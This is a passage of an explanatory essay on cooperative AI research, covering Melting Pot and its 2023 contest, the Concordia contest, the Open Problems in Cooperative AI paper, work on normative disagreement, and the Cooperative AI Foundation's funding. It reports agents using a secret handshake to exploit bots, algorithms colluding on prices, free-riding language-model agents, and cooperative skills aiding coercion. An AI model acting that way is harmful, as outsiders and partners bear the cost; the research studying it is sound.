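Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge flaws in the scores. They say rescaling makes agents look better than they are in some scenarios, including the Clean Up scenario with three free riders. In Coins, a two-player collecting game, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked successful by comparison, though none had learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of competent bots.

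*Melting Pot 2.0* treats pure conflict and pure common interest as "extreme cases", much as Schelling did, though neither it nor the 2021 paper cites him. The 2021 paper sorts substrates by whether players' interests conflict more than they correspond, but it puts the Prisoner's Dilemma under conflict in the text and under correspondence in a table.

### The 2023 contest

DeepMind and academic researchers then opened the test to outsiders, and more than 600 people took part. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. It cites Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining when it discusses players who fail to compromise because each prefers a different agreement.

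Teams had to submit agents for four substrates:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma**, the eight-player game with tokens.
- **Clean Up**, with seven players.
- **Territory: Rooms**, in which nine players earn rewards by claiming walls. They can also break into one another's rooms and remove rivals for the rest of the episode.
- **Allelopathic Harvest**, in which 16 players plant and eat berries. A colour ripens faster the more of it there is, so everybody gains from agreeing on one, but half the players prefer red and half prefer green. Planting also takes time that a player could spend eating.

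The last of these combines the conflict in Bach or Stravinsky with a free-rider problem.

Teams could study 22 public scenarios. The final tested agents on 51 others, running most entries for 80 episodes of each. For ten days before the final, teams could test agents on 12 of those 51 and adjust them based on the scores, but they couldn't see the bots' code. The organizers set the scale so that a score above 1 meant beating the best earlier agents. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1.

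Several of the eight used reinforcement learning. Cleaning earns no reward, so one team rewarded agents that had recently cleaned whenever any agent ate an apple. But the winning team, Marlshmallows, trained nothing and wrote separate rules for each game by hand.

In Clean Up, its agents first lined up against the west wall. After 35 steps, the two nearest the water went to clean and the others went to eat. One cleaner switched to eating if it had recently seen at least two other players in the water, and the other if it had seen at least three. In Territory: Rooms, the agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots so that they could recognise one another. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform it as a bot, then took over bots' walls and attacked bots within reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they preferred "defect" tokens.

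The top two teams ranked highest because of their results in a few substrates, and they did badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams on each substrate separately, and that the final scenarios had probably been too similar to the public ones.

### Cooperating, or exploiting partners?

The organizers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". They measured social welfare as the total reward of all players, but ranked teams by the mean return of the focal players alone. To connect the two, they chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting welfare. An agent could still score well without promoting welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a focal player who exploits a cooperator raises its own score from 3 to 4 but cuts the two players' total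 from 6 to 4.

The contest produced this kind of behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots badly off, especially teams using hand-written rules. In one recorded episode, two focal agents removed the only bot nearby and then shared the territory. The organizers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not planned for programmers who would write rules to exploit it.

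Agapiou and colleagues reject the seemingly obvious fix of using everyone's total reward as the main score, because that total is always zero in a zero-sum game and so can't rank agents across the whole suite. This reason is good for Melting Pot as a whole but weak for the contest, which had no zero-sum games.

The designers' alternative is to report the bots' results separately, giving both their mean return and how equally returns are spread among them. Leibo and colleagues tried this in 2021, leaving out zero-sum games and resident scenarios. On average, the bots earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, the reverse of the main ranking. The exceptions were the cooking games and a set of chemistry games, where the prosocial agents hadn't learned the task, so they made poor partners. In Chicken, the bots earned much more alongside prosocial agents, but their earnings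 were slightly less equal.

The two measures are more useful together than the bots' return is alone, because an agent could raise that return by letting others take everything. Universalization mode isn't enough by itself either, because agents with a secret handshake can do well when everyone knows it and still attack strangers.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to infer cooperative ability from the contest results. The organizers had tagged each of the 51 scenarios with the social skills it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these tags and fitted a statistical model to each entry. For each tag, the model multiplies the expected score by a number between 0 and 1. This number is the entry's estimated ability at the skill if the scenario requires it, and otherwise a "base chance" $\rho$ that is the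 same for all seven tags.

Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, but some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The researchers conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial behaviour.

The finding about base chances is weaker than it looks, because entries with high scores will tend to have a high $\rho$ almost by construction. In a scenario that requires none of the seven skills, the model's expected score is $\rho^7$, so raising $\rho$ from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the score from 0.48 to 0.70. When one skill is required, the score still has six factors of $\rho$ and only one for the skill. The finding that some weaker entries were better at reciprocity doesn't depend on this, but it rests on few scenarios for some skills, as the researchers acknowledge. The direct evidence from the bots'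 returns is more convincing.

### From beams to conversation

Agents in the Melting Pot contest could signal to one another only through their actions in the game. Its successor used language models instead. According to its official description, *The Concordia Contest*, these agents must cooperate through text despite competing interests, different values and possible misunderstandings. The contest is named after Concordia, a program for simulating groups of agents that interact in natural language.

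*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) keeps Melting Pot's central idea of testing agents in new social situations. It aims to measure how well an agent finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain. This measure is closer to Schelling's common interest than the focal player's return is, because a player who takes 4 and leaves a cooperator with 0 has a return of 4 but has found no mutual gain. But it is an improvement only if the scoring also counts what the partner gets. A ranking by individual reward would have put the free riders in Guo and colleagues' Cleanup games above Claude Opus 5.5, which kept cleaning.

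## What have Cooperative AI and its foundation built on the idea of mixed motives?

In December 2020, Allan Dafoe of Oxford University and seven DeepMind researchers, including Leibo, Hughes and McKee, circulated *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper named a new field, Cooperative AI, which studies how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. Its case for the field starts from Schelling's range of games. Dafoe's team thought machine learning had focused too much on games of pure conflict, at one end of that range.

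### How rare is pure conflict?

Suppose two players have two actions each, and each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. Each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the rows or the columns doesn't change the game, so there are 576/4 = 144 distinct games. The paper notes that the great majority of these leave the players some common interest. The two rankings are exact opposites in six games and identical in another six, so the remaining 132, or 92%, are mixed.

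Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by siding against the third. But counting the possible games doesn't show how often people or machines encounter each kind, because the 144 games may not be equally common. Dafoe and his colleagues believe that pure conflict is also rare in the real world, but they give no figures.

It does give figures for research, based on counts of citations to multi-agent papers grouped by keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional". About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

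The keywords are a rough proxy, as the team says, because a researcher may cite a paper on chess or poker for its algorithm and then apply the algorithm elsewhere. For example, the paper mentions a method from poker research that later improved play in mixed-motive games. The gap between fields is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference in interests, but I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

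The preference made sense, since two-player zero-sum games are easier to solve, partly because their equilibria are interchangeable. If each player follows a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs. But in Bach or Stravinsky, players who do this go to different concerts and both get nothing.

### Four capabilities in four small games

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists four things that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It introduces them through small games, beginning with a one-sided assurance game. Two researchers each choose a problem to work on, C or D:

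| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

The column player does better with C whatever the row player chooses. The row player is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. If the row player **understands** the column player's preferences, it chooses C and both get 1. If it doesn't, D is the better bet unless it thinks the column player will choose C with a probability above 11/21, or about 52%. If it wrongly chooses D, it gets 0 and the column player gets 0.5.

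In the paper's Stag Hunt, two players who hunt stag together get 1 each, a lone stag hunter loses 1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are equilibria, so knowing the payoffs isn't enough to determine which one the players will choose. Communication can settle this. If one player says "stag" and the other believes it, both then have a reason to hunt stag.

This works partly because of the payoffs the team chose. In Leibo and colleagues' Stag Hunt, by contrast, a hare hunter earns more if the other player hunts stag. A player who planned to hunt hare would still want to say "stag", so the other player would have little reason to believe it.

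Talk is even weaker in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If one driver announces "I'm going straight", the other may pretend not to hear. A credible **commitment** to going straight works, because the other driver then gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by not swerving. This prevents a crash, but the drivers' total is the same as if both had swerved, with 0.5 shifted from one to the other.

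In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate invites exploitation. A promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does leaves that player a choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but it is harder to make binding. The paper's real-world example of a conditional promise is a compact among US states, which agree to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have joined.

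**Institutions** are the rules around a game, from informal norms to contracts and governments. One way to change the Prisoner's Dilemma is to repeat it. With the paper's payoffs, defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5 instead of 1, and mutual defection earns 0. If one defection ends cooperation for good, a player who defects gains 0.5 now but loses 1 in every later round, so defecting brings no net gain once the discount factor reaches 1/3. Cooperation can therefore last, but learning agents may not find it. The agents in Gathering defected more when they gave future rewards more weight.

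The paper cites Schelling twice. *The Strategy of Conflict* is one of four works cited for the claim that the alignment of payoffs shapes how agents interact, and his 1971 article on segregation is cited as an example of early computer models of social systems. The pages on commitment don't cite him, although credible threats and promises are a main subject of *The Strategy of Conflict*. They mostly cite later work in economics and political science, along with a 1959 article about Hernán Cortés for the idea of burning one's boats.

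### Whose interests, and at whose expense?

AI alignment research aims to make a machine pursue the goals of its principal, the person or organization it acts for. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls this a "vertical" problem. If alignment succeeds, the machine and its principal have a pure common interest. Cooperative AI deals mainly with the "horizontal" problem that remains when there are several principals. If two perfectly aligned agents negotiate a house sale, one for the buyer and one for the seller, their interests still conflict because the buyer's and seller's do.

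Cooperative AI takes agents' preferences as given and looks for joint gains, which can come at the expense of others. Reputation systems help criminals trade on hidden websites, and pricing algorithms may learn to collude without communicating. Cooperative skills can also help an agent coerce others. An agent that understands others well can find their weaknesses, and the ability to make credible promises can also make its threats credible.

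Dafoe's team nevertheless hypothesizes that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argue that gains from cooperation add up, whereas gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train. They also point to the long trend in evolution and history towards larger cooperative groups. The argument about cancelling depends heavily on the gains being widely shared, so it offers little reassurance to someone whose agent is much weaker than the other side's. The team extends the argument to destructive power, using the example of nuclear deterrence. This seems to me its weakest step, because deterrence has been tested for less than a century.

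A more practical suggestion is to favour commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, over those that one party can make alone. In Chicken, neither driver would agree to a contract that gave up the 0.5 without getting something in return.

### When agents disagree about what counts as cooperation

The 2020 paper calls the problem of improving joint welfare "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents. Within a year, Dafoe had co-written *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which casts doubt on this. It points out that the mixed-motive games common in machine learning have a single outcome that everyone would call cooperative, while bargaining usually has several, and the parties prefer different ones.

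*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, opens with a house sale from Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. A board of directors authorizes its agent to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the buyer "wins", unless the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000, in which case there is no sale. A trained policy can be like that agent, with a standard for a fair deal already built in.

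To study this, the researchers made Bach or Stravinsky lopsided:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. Tossing a fair coin between them gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximizes the product of their average payoffs (4.5, against 4 for either concert). A reasonable principle supports each of these choices. In the ordinary version of the game, where the players' payoffs mirror each other, the coin toss is consistent with any impartial principle.

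The draft's experiments repeated the lopsided game many times with agents that play a form of tit-for-tat. These agents learn a cooperative policy from a chosen rule, and punish a partner that departs from it. One rule maximized the total reward, and the other subtracted a penalty for inequality. These are the average payoffs over 40 training runs:

| Rules | Trained | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
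| **Both maximize the total** | together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| **Both maximize the total** | separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| **Both penalize inequality** | together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Both penalize inequality** | separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **One of each** | separately | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Neither agent in the last row is greedy or afraid. Each is trying to cooperate, and they get nothing.

Researchers can cause the same failure without choosing any rule. LOLA, a learning method in which each agent accounts for how its own learning will affect the other's, settled on different outcomes in different runs. Agents trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34, but agents from separate runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70. LOLA agents from separate runs did cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

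Stastny and colleagues also built a grid game with two kinds of coin. The agents can take a "cooperation" coin only together, and it benefits one of them more, while each can take a "disagreement" coin of its own colour alone. An agent that cares about equality expects the one who gains less to take its own coin now and then, but an agent that maximizes the total may treat this as defection and punish it. On a scale where 1 is the best result under either rule, one such pairing scored 0.12. When the two players swapped rules, they scored 0.92, presumably because each then followed the rule that favoured the other and they had no reason to conflict.

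Their remedy is a "norm-adaptive" policy, which keeps a list of acceptable rules instead of a single rule. If the partner seems to be following a different acceptable rule, the agent draws again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour it classes as real defection. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent norm-adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one.

Flexibility has a price, which is easiest to see in the earlier draft. There, agents announce which rules they accept before playing the lopsided concert game, and chance picks one from the overlap. Player 1 (rows) does better under the total rule and player 2 (columns) under the equality rule:

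| | Accepts only equality | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts only the total** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Both players rank the outcomes as they would in Chicken. The best is to insist while the other gives way, and the worst is for both to insist. The agents are therefore now playing Chicken over the principle instead of arguing about the concert, and a player can win by binding itself to insist before the other does, as Schelling's buyer did.

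Stastny and colleagues show that better design can't remove this trade-off entirely. If each agent plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, neither can do better than if it had accepted the other's preferred equilibrium. In the lopsided game, player 1 therefore gets at most 2 from a mismatch, and player 2 at most 1. A policy that does better than this against stubborn partners is no longer part of an equilibrium, so some other agent can exploit it.

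The experiments make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The tit-for-tat agents knew each other's rewards exactly, whereas real negotiators have reasons to hide what they want. The flexible agents chose between two rules that the researchers had written. The researchers suggest training agents to discuss which rule to use, but they didn't test this.

### The foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds this kind of research, with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures. Dafoe and Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, are trustees, and their co-writers Leibo, Hughes and Kate Larson are advisors. Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote both papers on bargaining, is also a trustee, and he works as a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures.

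The foundation's stated purpose is to improve "the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all". It looks for work that is important, tractable and unlikely to happen without its money. It has also based a funding policy on the concern about coercion in the 2020 paper. It wants skills that reliably raise welfare to advance faster than skills that are equally useful for deception or threats. This aim is sensible but hard to apply, because a single skill, such as making commitments credible, can both raise welfare and aid deception or threats.

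To try to make the distinction measurable, the foundation gave 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop ways of measuring coercive capabilities in AI systems. An earlier grant of £166,370, for 2021 to 2023, helped Jakob Foerster, who had developed LOLA with colleagues, set up a laboratory at Oxford. The foundation also supported the Melting Pot contest. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers doctoral students $7,000 a year for computing and conferences, but does not cover tuition or living costs.

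In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* summarizes the report's argument that groups of interacting agents can fail in ways that single agents can't, including conflict, collusion, unstable dynamics and new security weaknesses. Making agents better at cooperating could reduce conflict, in which they miss gains they could have shared, but worsen collusion, in which they gain together at the expense of outsiders.

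The fund itself opened on June 11, 2026. The partners are the foundation, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British research funding agency, with support from Google's charitable arm. They offered up to $10 million in all, in grants lasting one to two years. The lower tier goes up to $300,000 and the upper tier up to $1 million, so the money would cover ten projects at the maximum. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists four areas:

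- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of how networks of agents behave and fail
- protocols for identity, reputation and commitment between agents
- ways to monitor and control large populations of agents

The announcement describes these systems as "multi-principal" rather than mixed-motive. The two terms overlap, since agents that work for different people will usually have partly different interests, but "multi-principal" refers to who deployed the agents and doesn't specify their payoffs. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes the past decade as one spent making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, a description that leaves out the company's own work on Gathering, Cleanup and Melting Pot.

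Applications closed in early August. The partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026, but the foundation's blog listed none by October 26.
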